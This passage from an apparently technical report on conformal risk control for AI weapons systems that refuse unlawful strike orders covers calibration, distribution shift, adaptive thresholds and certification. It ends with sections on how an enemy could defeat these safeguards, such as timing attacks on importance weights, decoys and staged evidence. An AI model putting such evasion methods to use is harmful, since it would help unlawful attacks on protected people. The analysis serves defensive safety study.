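| 19 | 0 | 4.8 points | no threshold qualifies |
| 99 | 4 | 2.2 points | 1 |
| 322 | 15 | 1.2 points | 10 |
| 999 | 49 | 0.7 points | 40 |

With 99 examples, the extra confidence lowers the average missed refusal rate to 2%. In the running example, a threshold with that rate refuses 17.2% of lawful orders instead of 8.8%. To meet a 0.1% limit with 90% confidence, the developer needs 2,302 examples of unlawful orders, and the system must refuse all of them.

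High-probability guarantees also need independent examples from one population, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. They are still the better match for a system that uses one threshold for thousands of orders, because its commander needs to know how that threshold performs, not how all the thresholds that calibration might have produced would perform on average.

### Kinds of order

Both guarantees also average over different kinds of orders. Suppose 5% of unlawful orders are orders to attack surrendering soldiers. A system that missed all of these and caught every other unlawful order would meet a 5% limit exactly.

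If the system can detect which group an order belongs to, such as day or night, the developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each group. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that the average guarantee then holds within every group. Each group needs its own examples, so ten groups with 99 unlawful orders each would require 990 examples in total.

Applying a separate threshold to each kind of unlawful order is harder, because a system that could reliably recognise an order to attack surrendering soldiers would already refuse it. Instead, the developer can use a result of Angelopoulos and colleagues on controlling several risks at once, which involves computing a threshold for each kind and applying the strictest one to every order. Each kind then meets its limit on average, but the kind that needs the strictest threshold determines how many lawful orders the system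 refuses.

When inputs vary continuously, as images do, no useful method can guarantee a 5% error rate for every individual input without further assumptions. The developer instead has to choose which groups of inputs matter, and the guarantee does not cover a group that nobody thought of.

### Calibrating on unlawful orders alone

The worked example uses only unlawful orders, so the guarantee still holds if they make up a larger share of all orders, as long as they look the same as before.

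Calibrating on all orders together would lose this protection. Suppose the loss is 1 when the system carries out an unlawful order and 0 otherwise. If one order in 1,000 is unlawful, the average loss can't exceed 0.1%, so a system that never refused would meet a 5% target. Matching a 5% missed refusal rate would require a target of 0.005%, which takes at least 19,999 labelled orders to calibrate. A tenfold rise in the share of unlawful orders would then raise the average loss to ten times the target.

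Calibrating on unlawful orders does not protect against a change in how they look. If smoke lowers their scores by 0.5, a threshold of 1.355 misses 12.6% of them instead of 5%. Weighted versions of conformal risk control can correct for some shifts, online versions move the threshold as feedback arrives, and robust versions allow for limited tampering.

Collecting the examples is a more basic problem. If one order in 1,000 is unlawful, developers would have to label about 99,000 orders to find 99 real unlawful ones. They are more likely to write their own, as Mavi and colleagues did with their requests. Exchangeability then fails from the start unless real unlawful orders resemble the invented ones, and an order that an officer has phrased to look routine probably does not.

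The developer can limit false refusals in the same way, by calibrating on lawful orders. In the running example, limiting missed refusals to 5% requires a threshold of at most 1.355, and limiting false refusals to 5% requires one of at least 1.645. No single threshold meets both limits, but the two-cutoff design can meet both by deferring orders that score between these values. The system then carries out 5% of unlawful orders and refuses 5% of lawful ones outright. At 1,000 targets a day, it would refuse about 50 and defer about 38.

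This is conformal prediction with two labels. An order that scores between the cutoffs gets a set containing both labels, "lawful" and "unlawful", and the human has to decide which is correct.

### Errors among the orders carried out

A commander may care more about the share of executed orders that result in wrongful acts. Gogulapati's certificate limited an error rate of this form. This share is harder to control because a stricter threshold changes both its numerator, the number of wrongful acts, and its denominator, the number of orders carried out.

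Suppose a system carries out 1,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. A stricter threshold would stop 200 of the lawful orders and one of the unlawful ones. Missed refusals would fall from 10 to 9, but the unlawful share of the orders carried out would rise from 1% to 1.13% (9 of 799). This can happen when some unlawful orders have very low scores, for example because a hospital looks like a barracks.

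The proof of conformal risk control fails here because its last step assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. In their counterexample, a bad threshold can pass by chance. For example, there might be 100 bad thresholds, each with a true error rate of 10% and independent errors, plus a safe threshold that makes no errors. With 99 examples and a 5% target, each bad threshold has a 2.5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 92%, so the expected error is 9.2%. The real problem is milder because errors at neighbouring refusal thresholds are strongly correlated.

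One repair is to replace the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but it is very cautious unless the original loss rises little, if at all, as the threshold gets stricter.

Three papers from 2026 give other solutions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) calculates how far the expected loss can exceed the target when a developer chooses among m thresholds using n independent examples. The excess is at most of order √(log m / n), and the paper proves that the standard rule does no better in the worst case. For 100 thresholds and a maximum loss of 1, the bound is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.8 points with 10,000. The developer can subtract the bound from the target in advance. A 5% target would then become 3.2% with 10,000 examples, but would be impossible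 with 1,000. A 0.1% target would require more than three million examples. The bound doesn't account for the low variance of rare errors, but the paper also derives bounds that are tighter when the variance is low.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relies instead on stability, meaning that adding or removing one example barely changes the result. To control the error rate among the answers, which is a ratio, Angelopoulos assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer and α to an abstention. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among the answers is at most α. A stricter threshold can raise or lower the average loss because it can turn both correct and wrong answers into abstentions.

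One test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target. The estimated allowance for instability was only 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction, while *Learn then Test* was much more cautious. Angelopoulos estimates the allowance by resampling the calibration data, but has not proved that this is always valid. The paper's bound also adds the allowance directly to the error rate among the answers, when the allowance should first be divided by the action rate. Dividing makes little difference for a system that acts on 95% of orders, but it makes the allowance ten times larger for one that acts on 10%.

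A system can also achieve a low error rate by hardly ever acting. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore certifies the error rate together with a minimum action rate and a lower bound on usefulness. Usefulness is the value of accepted cases minus a penalty for abstentions. If no threshold passes, the procedure reports that none is feasible. It could certify action rates 22 points higher than a standard method on one image-segmentation benchmark, but the standard method did better on another.

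All these methods are hard to use at the very low error rates that matter when unlawful orders are rare. In the running example, with a threshold of 1.645, about one in 10,800 of the orders carried out is unlawful. If the limit were one in 10,000, the ImageNet allowance of 0.006 would be 60 times that limit, and a direct test at 90% confidence would need at least 23,025 accepted orders with none unlawful.

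A developer can more easily limit missed refusals and then calculate what share of the orders carried out is unlawful. If the system fails to refuse at most 5% of unlawful orders, at most one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the system acts on at least 90% of all orders, then at most about one in 18,000 of the orders it carries out is unlawful. The calibration set supports only the 5% limit, so the developer has to establish separately how many of the orders received are unlawful, and that proportion can change with the campaign.

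## Adjusting the threshold with data from the new setting

A unit that moves to a new theatre soon collects thousands of images and orders that nobody has yet labelled lawful or unlawful. Importance weighting uses this unlabelled material to correct a threshold for covariate shift. It weights each calibration example by how much more likely its input is in the new theatre than in the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) brought the technique into conformal prediction, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to conformal risk control. Their experiments use wing-noise measurements, simulated data and question answering, so none tests a military refusal score.

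### The weighted rule

The weight w(x) of an input x is its probability in the theatre divided by its probability in the calibration data. To limit missed refusals to α, the developer takes n unlawful calibration orders and, for each incoming order x, finds the highest threshold t at which

[w(x₁)L₁(t) + … + w(xₙ)Lₙ(t) + w(x)B] / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)] ≤ α

As before, Lᵢ(t) is the loss on the i-th calibration order at threshold t, and B, the largest possible loss, is 1. If no threshold qualifies, the system refuses the order. When all weights are equal, this rule is the same as the ordinary one.

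Suppose 900 of the 1,000 unlawful orders in the calibration set came by day and 100 by night, while in the theatre half of unlawful orders come by night. Each daytime order gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night order a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. At some threshold the system misses 18 of the daytime orders and 20 of the night ones. The ordinary rule gives an adjusted miss rate of 3.9%, which meets a 5% target. The weighted rule gives about 11%, so the developer has to lower the threshold.

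Covariate shift changes one step of the proof. The probability that the new order is a particular one of the n + 1 orders is now proportional to that order's weight, rather than equal for all of them as it is under exchangeability. Tibshirani and colleagues call this weighted exchangeability.

An order's own weight also affects its threshold, because the rule assumes the worst possible loss for that order. In the example, the calibration weights sum to 1,000, so the system refuses any order with a weight above about 53, whatever its score. This is a cautious way to handle unusual orders, but it produces a false refusal whenever such an order is lawful.

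The guarantee has these conditions:

- The shift is a covariate shift, so an input has the same chance of being unlawful in both settings.
- The two settings overlap, meaning that any input that can occur in the theatre could also have occurred in the calibration data. If no calibration image could contain snow, no weighting can prepare the threshold for snow.
- The developer knows the weights, at least up to a constant factor, which cancels in the formula.

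The developer needs weights for unlawful orders but sees only unlabelled orders. Under covariate shift, unlabelled orders are enough, because the weights for unlawful orders equal the weights for all orders times a constant. This fails if the developer invented the unlawful examples, because those examples then come from a different source than the unlabelled calibration inputs.

### Bounds that need no weights

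A developer who cannot estimate the weights may still be able to cap them. If no input is more than W times likelier in the theatre than in the calibration setting, the error rate in the theatre is at most W times the calibration rate, so a 1% error rate could rise to as much as W%. This bound follows from an identity that Aldirawi and colleagues use, in which the expected loss in the theatre equals the expected value of the weight times the loss in the calibration setting. Replacing every weight with W cannot lower that value.

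The missed refusal rate in the theatre is at most W times the rate in calibration, where W is the maximum weight. It reaches that bound only if every error falls on inputs with the maximum weight. In the day and night example, W is 5 and the missed refusal rate in calibration is 3.8%, so the bound is 19%, while the expected rate in the theatre is 11%.

To guarantee that the system obeys at most 5% of unlawful orders in the theatre when W is 5, the developer can calibrate it to obey at most 1%. In the running example, where lawful orders score 0 on average and unlawful orders 3, this lowers the threshold to 0.674, and the system refuses 25% of lawful orders instead of 8.8%. If W is 50, the developer has to calibrate for 0.1%, and the system refuses more than half of lawful orders.

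Another bound covers every kind of shift, using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version that adds up this distance over all calibration examples. When the examples are independent draws from one source, a single distance is enough, and the expected error rises by at most that distance times B. If smoke lowers unlawful scores by 0.5, the distance is about 0.2, so under the bound a 5% missed refusal rate could rise to 25%, although the actual figure is 12.6%. The bound is of little use for strict targets, because it adds the same 20 points even when the original rate is 0.1%.

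### What weighting costs

Unequal weights make a calibration set's effective sample size smaller than its actual size. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective size as (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). In the day and night example, the 1,000 orders have an effective sample size of about 360.

The loss in effective sample size can be much larger. Suppose ten of 1,000 examples have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. The weights sum to 995 and their squares to 25,247.5, so the effective sample size is about 39. The ten heavy examples carry about half of the total weight, slightly more than 5% each. A threshold that misses even one heavy example therefore cannot meet a 5% target for most incoming orders, even if it catches the other 999 examples.

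The effective sample size falls quickly as the shift grows. If one normally distributed feature of the input moves by one standard deviation, 1,000 examples count as 368. If it moves by two, they count as 18. If five independent features each move by one standard deviation, they count as about 7.

Tibshirani and colleagues compared ordinary and weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 records of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They predicted noise from five features and aimed for prediction sets that would cover the true value 90% of the time. In each of 5,000 trials, they calibrated on a random quarter of the records and resampled the test records to create a shift in two features. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

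Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weighting. Without shift, the ordinary method's coverage varied almost as much when it used only as many examples as the effective sample size, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the same reason for the less reliable coverage of weighted conformal prediction.

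### Estimating the weights

In the wing-noise test, the researchers knew the true weights because they had created the shift, but a unit in the field has to estimate them. The usual way is to train a classifier to tell theatre inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input the probability p of coming from the theatre, the input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This method needs no legal labels. In the same test, weights estimated with either of two standard classifiers, logistic regression and random forests, gave 91.0% coverage.

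That test was easy for logistic regression, because the shift had exactly the form it assumes. Random forests sometimes gave much wider prediction intervals. In about 2% of cases they assigned a probability of 1 to an input coming from the shifted data, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers had to keep the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Images have thousands of pixels instead of five features, and a classifier may separate desert images from city images perfectly, in which case the estimated weights are all zero or infinite.

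Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way around this problem when the shift comes from changes in a few simple variables. If only the share of night orders has changed, and night images look as they did before, the developer can calculate the weights from the two shares, as in the example above, without comparing whole images.

Aldirawi and colleagues show that, at a fixed threshold, the weighted estimate of the error rate can be off by as much as B times the average error in the weights. If the weights are wrong by 0.02 on average, a measured error rate of 5% could really be 7%.

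Wang and Goel cap extreme weights and raise the coverage target to make up for the resulting bias (*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, 2026). Capping the ten heavy weights in the earlier example at 10 would increase the effective sample size from 39 to 284. But it would also discard 40% of the total weight, so the measured error rate could be too low by up to 40 percentage points. Capping works better when it removes little weight. If it removed 2%, a developer could aim for a 3% error rate to guarantee a rate of at most 5%.

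### Recalibrating as examples accumulate

A unit may add calibration examples every month and recompute the threshold each time. A guarantee with 90% confidence usually applies to one calibration size chosen in advance, so each recalculation raises the chance that at least one threshold lets the error rate exceed the limit. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a correction that, with a stated confidence, keeps the true error rate below the limit at every calibration size at once. It also works under distribution shift if the developer knows the weights that correct for the shift.

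The developer subtracts the correction from the target and requires the weighted error on the calibration set to stay below the result. Under shift, the correction depends mainly on the effective sample size. At 90% confidence, even with the best tuning constant, the correction falls below 5 percentage points only when the effective sample size exceeds about 2,300. With an effective sample size of 39, it is nearly 40 points, so a system with a 5% limit would have to refuse everything. Hultberg and colleagues leave open what happens when the weights are wrong.

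### When the system also has to act

A commander also needs the system to act, and might require that at most a share α of the orders it carries out be wrongful and that its action rate be at least β. Yu and Liu's certificate covers both requirements when conditions stay the same. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies them under covariate shift, with an application to question answering. Its procedure either finds a threshold that meets both requirements with a stated confidence or issues no certificate.

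It can be impossible to meet both a cap on wrong answers and a floor on the action rate. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and a system gets 5% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones wrong. If at most 10% of its answers may be wrong, it can answer all the easy questions and half of the hard ones, an action rate of 75%. No threshold on a score that only separates easy from hard questions can do better, so the system can't meet a floor of 80% however much data the developer collects.

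Below that maximum, certification requires labelled examples from the old setting, to check whether the system's answers are right, and unlabelled inputs from the new setting, to count how often it would act. Let s be the gap between the highest possible action rate and the floor, and κ the amount by which the error rate of the last accepted cases exceeds the cap. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a developer who knows the weights needs about β/(κs)² labelled examples and β/s² unlabelled ones.

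In the example, κ is 0.10. An action-rate floor of 70% requires on the order of 28,000 labelled and 280 unlabelled examples, while a floor of 74% requires about 740,000 labelled and 7,400 unlabelled. Lowering the floor by four points therefore reduces the number of labelled examples needed by more than 95%.

Liu and colleagues also prove that both kinds of data are necessary in roughly these amounts. They construct pairs of situations that are almost impossible to tell apart with fewer examples, even though both demands can be met in one and not in the other. The proof covers caps between 20% and 90%, far looser than any a commander would accept for unlawful attacks.

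Their most important negative result applies when the developer knows only that no weight exceeds some bound of 2 or more. No procedure can then reliably certify every achievable case, at any sample size. They prove this for a cap of 50% and a floor of 50%. However much data the developer has, there are cases in which the system could act on 75% of inputs within the cap, yet no valid procedure can be relied on to certify even 50%. Roughly, the weights can vary so finely from one input to the next that the developer cannot tell from any finite sample whether the inputs that became more common are the ones the system gets wrong.

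The developer therefore has to assume something about the shift. In the practical version of the procedure, the developer divides inputs into groups fixed in advance, such as day and night, and assumes that all inputs in a group have the same weight. The developer then estimates those weights, adds a safety margin for errors in them, and tests the cap and the floor at each candidate threshold.

Liu and colleagues audited this procedure and several others in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs in each.

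| Method | Settings with any certificate | Settings with significantly too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights, with safety margin | 8 | 0 |
| Cap tested, floor ignored | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Plain estimates, no safety margin | 1,024 | 662 |
| Worst case over possible weights | 0 | 0 |

Weighted conformal prediction did badly in the audit because it limits the average error over all inputs and does not guarantee any action rate. This result is a reason not to use the method where such a guarantee is needed.

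The practical procedure, which estimates the weights, made no false certifications, but it rarely certified anything. The version with exact weights certified 575 of the 1,016 settings where the practical procedure did not, so at least those 575 were achievable. In one setting, the exact version certified in every run with 16,384 examples, while the practical procedure required 1,048,576. Some of that 64-fold difference comes from other details of the two procedures. With about a million examples, the practical procedure always certified when there were four groups and never when there were 16. Splitting the data by day or night, city or desert, clear or hazy air, and which of two cameras was used produces 16 groups.

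In the test on real data, the system moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories. Liu and colleagues set a cap of 10% wrong answers, a floor of 60% and a confidence of 95%. They tried two language models and resampled the data 1,000 times for each. The procedure issued no certificate in any of the 2,000 runs.

They then used the labels of the news questions to check whether the demand could be met. With a cap of 10%, the highest action rate was about 5% for Llama-3-8B and 21% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even with a cap of 20%, the better model reached only 52.5%. Withholding the certificate was therefore almost certainly right, but this is weak evidence that the procedure works well, because it also withheld the certificate in 99% of the simulated settings. With Llama-3-8B, the method without a safety margin certified the system in 99.9% of runs, even though about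 28% of the answers were wrong.

### What a missing certificate means for a commander

The same conflict between acting and being safe arises when the limit is on missed refusals. Suppose a commander wants at most 5% missed refusals and an action rate of at least 90%. In the running example, a threshold of 1.355 meets both goals, and the system carries out about 91% of orders. If smoke lowers the scores of unlawful orders by 0.5, the threshold must drop to 0.855 to keep missed refusals at 5%. The action rate then falls to 80%, and more data cannot bring it back to 90%.

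The commander can accept the lower action rate and have people review the other 200 of every 1,000 targets. Keeping the old threshold preserves the rate but lets 12.6% of unlawful orders through.

When the procedure issues no certificate, the commander can see whether the cap or the floor failed its test, but not why. The cap can fail because the demand is impossible, there are too few labels, or the weights are too uncertain. These problems have different remedies, so a developer who buys more labels may be spending money on a demand that the system can never meet. Liu and colleagues could tell that their demand was impossible only because they had labels from the new setting, which a unit in a new theatre usually lacks.

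### Why an enemy undermines the weights

The unit estimates its weights from inputs that the enemy can influence. Suppose that, at a given threshold, the system misses 2% of unlawful orders by day and 20% by night. An enemy who hides among civilians could stay inactive at night while the unit collects its unlabelled sample. The share of night orders then matches the calibration data, and the developer keeps the threshold, expecting the system to miss 3.8% of unlawful orders. If the enemy then moves only at night, and all unlawful orders therefore come at night, the system misses 20% of them.

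The enemy can also force a stricter threshold by repeatedly showing a few strange decoys during data collection. This would give some rare calibration examples enormous weights and sharply reduce the effective sample size. The developer would then have to set a threshold at which the system refuses more lawful orders.

Deception can also break the assumption of covariate shift. Suppose one truck in 1,000 carried prisoners when the developer collected the calibration data, and the enemy now puts prisoners in one truck in ten. The trucks look the same from the air, so the scores and the estimated weights do not change, but many more of the attacks are now unlawful. If the enemy instead paints red crosses on munitions trucks, the system refuses to attack vehicles that may be lawful targets. To correct for either trick, the weights would have to depend on the right answer as well as the image,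 and estimating them would require labels from the theatre. A different method adapts the threshold to labels that arrive during use.

Even accurate estimates of each group's share can miss a targeted change within a group. Liu and colleagues simulated shifts in which the inputs the system got wrong became more common within a single group. The group's total share did not reveal this, and the procedure certified thresholds that violated the limits. An enemy could cause the same failure by using only the kind of night-time disguise that the vision system handles worst.

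*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard weighted method assumes the new distribution is fixed in advance and does not depend on the calibration data. An enemy can break this assumption by watching which targets the system attacks, learning roughly where the threshold lies, and choosing inputs accordingly. The paper also describes a version that allows this dependence, but to calculate its weights, the unit would need to know how the enemy reacts.

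The worst-case bound avoids estimation, but it still needs a value of W that the enemy cannot exceed. If one calibration image in 10,000 shows a certain type of bus, an enemy who puts such buses in a tenth of all images raises their weight to 1,000. The bound then no longer rules out any error rate, even if the original rate was 1%. An input that could never have occurred in the calibration data has no finite weight, so guarantees against arbitrary inputs need other methods.

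Weights are more trustworthy when they depend on things the enemy does not control. If a unit decides to fly half its missions at night instead of a tenth, it can take the new share from its own flight schedule, and the enemy cannot change that figure by deceiving the cameras.

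## Updating the threshold from feedback in the field

Weighting corrects a threshold using unlabelled inputs, but a unit that later learns which of its system's decisions were wrong can use that feedback instead. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold slightly after each case, and its long-run error rate approaches the target on any sequence of cases, including one an enemy has chosen. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method and tested it on stock prices. Later tests use exam questions, medical images and text classification, not military orders.

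### The update rule

To limit missed refusals, a developer applies the rule to unlawful orders only. The system keeps a working level αₜ, which starts at the target α, and sets its threshold so that it would miss a share αₜ of the unlawful orders in the calibration set. After the t-th unlawful order, the level changes:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the system carried out the order and 0 if it refused, and γ is the step size. With a step of 0.01 and a target of 5%, each missed refusal lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points and each correct refusal raises it by 0.05 points. In the running example, one miss lowers the threshold from 1.355 to 1.255, which raises false refusals from 8.8% to 10.5%.

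Unlawful orders are too rare for the rule to work on all orders together: the level would rise until the system refused nothing.

If smoke raises the missed refusal rate from 5% to 12.6%, as in the earlier example, the rule needs about 90 unlawful orders on average to bring the rate back to within a percentage point of the target. At one unlawful order a day, that would take about three months. With a step of 0.05, it would need only about 18 orders, but two misses in quick succession would make the system refuse everything. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 and warn that a large step makes the method oscillate.

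In their stock-market test, Gibbs and Candès tried to predict a range that would contain the next day's volatility 90% of the time. The adaptive method's success rate over 500-day windows varied no more than chance would explain. A fixed level failed badly on some stocks, such as Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The four stocks they show in detail are ones where the fixed level clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

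### Why the bound holds for any sequence

The proof is short:

- If the level falls below 0, the system refuses everything. It then cannot miss an unlawful order, so the level rises again.
- If the level exceeds 1, the system carries out everything. The next unlawful order is then a miss, so the level falls.
- No single change is larger than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
- Adding up all the changes gives αₜ₊₁ = α₁ + γ(αT − M) at t = T, where M is the number of misses in T cases.

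Rearranging the last line gives the bound:

|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

The argument involves no probabilities, so the bound holds even against an enemy who knows the rule and picks each case after seeing the current threshold.

With a step of 0.01 and a starting level of 5%, the missed refusal rate after T unlawful orders is within 96/T of the target. After 200 orders, that bound is 48 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. It narrows to about 1 point after 10,000 orders, which would take 27 years at one unlawful order a day.

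The 48 points come from the harmless case, where the system misses fewer than 5% of unlawful orders. For the dangerous case, where it misses more than 5%, the same proof shows that the number of misses can exceed 5% of cases by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, or 6 orders. The system can therefore miss at most 16 of the first 200 unlawful orders, or 8%.

### Disasters inside a good average

That limit applies to the missed refusal rate over all cases since the first, so a long period without misses allows a run of them later. After 1,900 correct refusals in a row, the level has risen from 5% to 100%. The system can then miss 106 unlawful orders in a row before the level drops below zero. Over all 2,006 cases, the missed refusal rate is 5.3%, well within the bound.

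An enemy could produce a run of correct refusals by driving clearly marked ambulances past the drones. Each refusal would loosen the threshold a little, until the system no longer recognised protected vehicles with partly hidden markings.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction (2025)* calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the stream. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, therefore also report the worst stretch of 100 or 250 consecutive cases, and a commander could ask for the same figure.

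A developer can also cap the level. With a cap of 10%, the system can miss at most 11 orders in a row. The limit of 6 excess misses still holds, because a cap only makes the system more cautious, but the half of the bound that keeps the system from being too cautious is lost.

*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction (2026)* describes controllers whose errors may never exceed a target share of the cases so far. With a 5% target, the system can't miss any of the first 19 unlawful orders. To guarantee that on any sequence, it has to refuse every order until it has seen all 19, which would take almost three weeks at one unlawful order a day. Unused errors also accumulate, so after 1,900 cases without a miss, the rule allows 100 misses in a row.

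Neither guarantee limits false refusals. A system that ignored its inputs, refusing everything 19 times out of 20 and carrying out everything the other time, would on average miss 5% of unlawful orders and refuse 95% of lawful ones.

### Late and missing verdicts

The rule assumes that the true verdict on each case arrives before the next case, but in combat an investigation can take weeks. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, prove bounds for late and lost verdicts. For any data and any delays of up to d cases, the gap is at most B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T, where B here is the largest possible score and η is the step size.

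Their rule moves a single threshold whenever a verdict arrives. El Halabi and Brandt analyse a rule that handles a fixed delay of τ cases by running τ separate levels in turn. Each level learns separately, so the bound is τ times as large. The table applies the bounds to 10,000 cases with a step of 0.01, a largest score of 1 and a 5% target.

| Verdicts | Rule | Largest gap from the target |
|---|---|---|
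| Up to 100 cases late | One threshold | 2 points |
| Up to 1,000 cases late | One threshold | 11 points |
| 10 cases late | Separate levels | 9.6 points |
| 100 cases late | Separate levels | 96 points |
| 10% arrive at once, the rest never | One threshold | 1.1 points |
| Up to 100 cases late, at most 20 open investigations | One threshold | 9 points |
| Up to 100 cases late, at most 5 open investigations | One threshold | 15 points |

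When there is limited capacity to follow up cases, Wang and Simeone choose at random which ones to follow up and give each verdict more weight to make up for the missing ones. Their bounds for lost verdicts and limited capacity apply to the expected error rate.

Delay also makes the threshold less stable. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization (2026)* notes that a system may make several decisions before an update takes effect, so the threshold can overshoot. How much a delay matters depends on how quickly conditions change. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the ratio of the delay to the time over which past errors remained informative predicted performance well when errors drifted gradually, but less well when conditions switched between regimes.

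Two other papers extend the theory to missing outcomes. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data (2026)* allows outcomes to arrive up to D rounds late or not at all, though some error terms become D times as large. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback (2026)* covers a learner that receives an outcome only when it requests one, much as a unit might choose which strikes to investigate.

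Refused orders are the hardest case. A unit that receives verdicts only on orders it carried out records every miss but no correct refusals, so the level can only fall. Starting from 5%, six misses are enough to make the system refuse everything. It then receives no more verdicts, so it never recovers. To prevent this, lawyers have to review refused orders or a random sample of them. At a threshold of 1.355 and 1,000 targets a day, the system refuses about 89 a day, so lawyers who sample one in ten would review about nine a day.

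### False verdicts

The bound limits recorded errors. An enemy that controls the ground where a strike landed also controls much of the evidence about whom the strike killed.

If the unit identifies every unlawful order it refuses but only half of those it carries out, the rule brings the recorded rate of missed refusals to 5%, while the true rate settles at about 9.5%. The same happens when investigators can reach only half the sites, even if the enemy hides nothing.

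Staged evidence can lower the threshold. If the enemy makes six lawful strikes in a row look like attacks on civilians, the threshold drops from 5% to −0.7% and the system refuses every order. It takes about 14 correct refusals to bring the threshold back to zero. At one unlawful order a day, the unit loses two weeks of strikes, or about 14,000 targets.

### Conformal Selective Acting

A different approach lets the system act only after feedback has shown that a threshold is safe. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a method of this kind for specialist language models, such as one that answers a hospital's clinical questions. The method limits the share of wrong answers among those the system gives. With high probability, that share never exceeds the limit by more than a margin that shrinks as the system gives more answers.

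For each of 15 candidate thresholds, the method places a series of bets that the threshold is safe, starting with a stake of 1. A correct answer increases the stake and a wrong one reduces it. If the threshold is unsafe, the stake cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 300 is at most 1 in 300. The method certifies a threshold when its stake reaches 300. The system uses the most permissive certified threshold and does not act until it has one.

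At a 5% target, the paper's betting rule is cautious. Even with no errors, the stake grows by only 0.28% per answer, so certification takes about 2,060 correct answers in a row. Calibration data can supply some of these answers in advance. If the target were at most one unlawful order per 10,000 carried out, the same rule would need about 570 million orders without an unlawful one. Betting the maximum the method permits would reduce this to about 114,000.

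Khosravi and Huo tested the method on question sets sorted by the model's confidence and then rearranged, for example with easy questions first and hard ones later. They ran each of the 16 combinations of ordering and target ten times.

| Method | What it was designed to guarantee | Runs that exceeded the target, of 160 | Combinations in which it never acted, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | Error rate among answers at every moment | 0 | 9 |
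| Conformal risk control | Average error on exchangeable data | 36 | 9 |
| *Learn then Test* | Error rate on exchangeable data, with stated confidence | 40 | 10 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Long-run average error over all cases | 135 | 0 |
| Always answering | Nothing | 160 | 0 |

In the paper's results, Conformal Selective Acting never acted in nine of the 16 combinations, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it was the only method to stay within the limit and also act in every setting. Most of those nine targets were probably out of reach. Eight of the nine combinations used medical exam questions with a target of 5% or 10%, and the method also did not act at those targets in a separate test with the same questions in random order.

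The other methods' failures are weak evidence against them, because the test measured them against a guarantee they do not offer. The test is also less hostile than the paper's term "adversarial" implies. Three of the combinations used random order, and in the other 13 nobody changed the questions or reacted to the system's behaviour.

The guarantee also assumes that a safe threshold stays safe, but an enemy would try to make it unsafe. In the main version of the method, certificates are permanent, so the threshold can only become more permissive, even if an enemy finds a disguise that works. A second version cancels all certificates at fixed intervals, and after each restart the system needs roughly 100 to 400 cases before it can act again.

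Like adaptive conformal inference, the method needs verdicts on refused cases. Without them, it cannot certify any threshold looser than the current one, and a system that starts with no certificate never acts. Checking a random sample is enough in theory but takes longer. On a set of maths problems with a target error rate of 40%, checking one answer in ten increased the average wait for the first certificate from 70 cases to 705. The running error rate rose above the target in 6 of 20 runs instead of 1, although the final average was well below it.

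Khosravi and Huo also reversed up to 20% of the verdicts at random to test the effect of wrong feedback. The error rate stayed below the 30% target, but the action rate fell from 59.8% to 35.0%. Random mistakes are much easier to withstand than false verdicts on the cases an enemy most wants to hide.

### Shifts that nobody has labelled

A unit may have to act before it has any feedback from a new setting. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well certified thresholds hold up in that situation. They used language models that chose among fixed options, for example to identify what a bank customer wanted. They certified thresholds on familiar data and then counted violations in nine changed settings, with three training runs each.

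With a 10% target, the full system exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests when it used a small model, and answered 33% of the questions. With a larger model, it exceeded the target in 6 of 27 tests and answered 60%. With a 5% target, it never exceeded the target, but only because it answered almost no questions (0% with the small model and 1.4% with the larger one).

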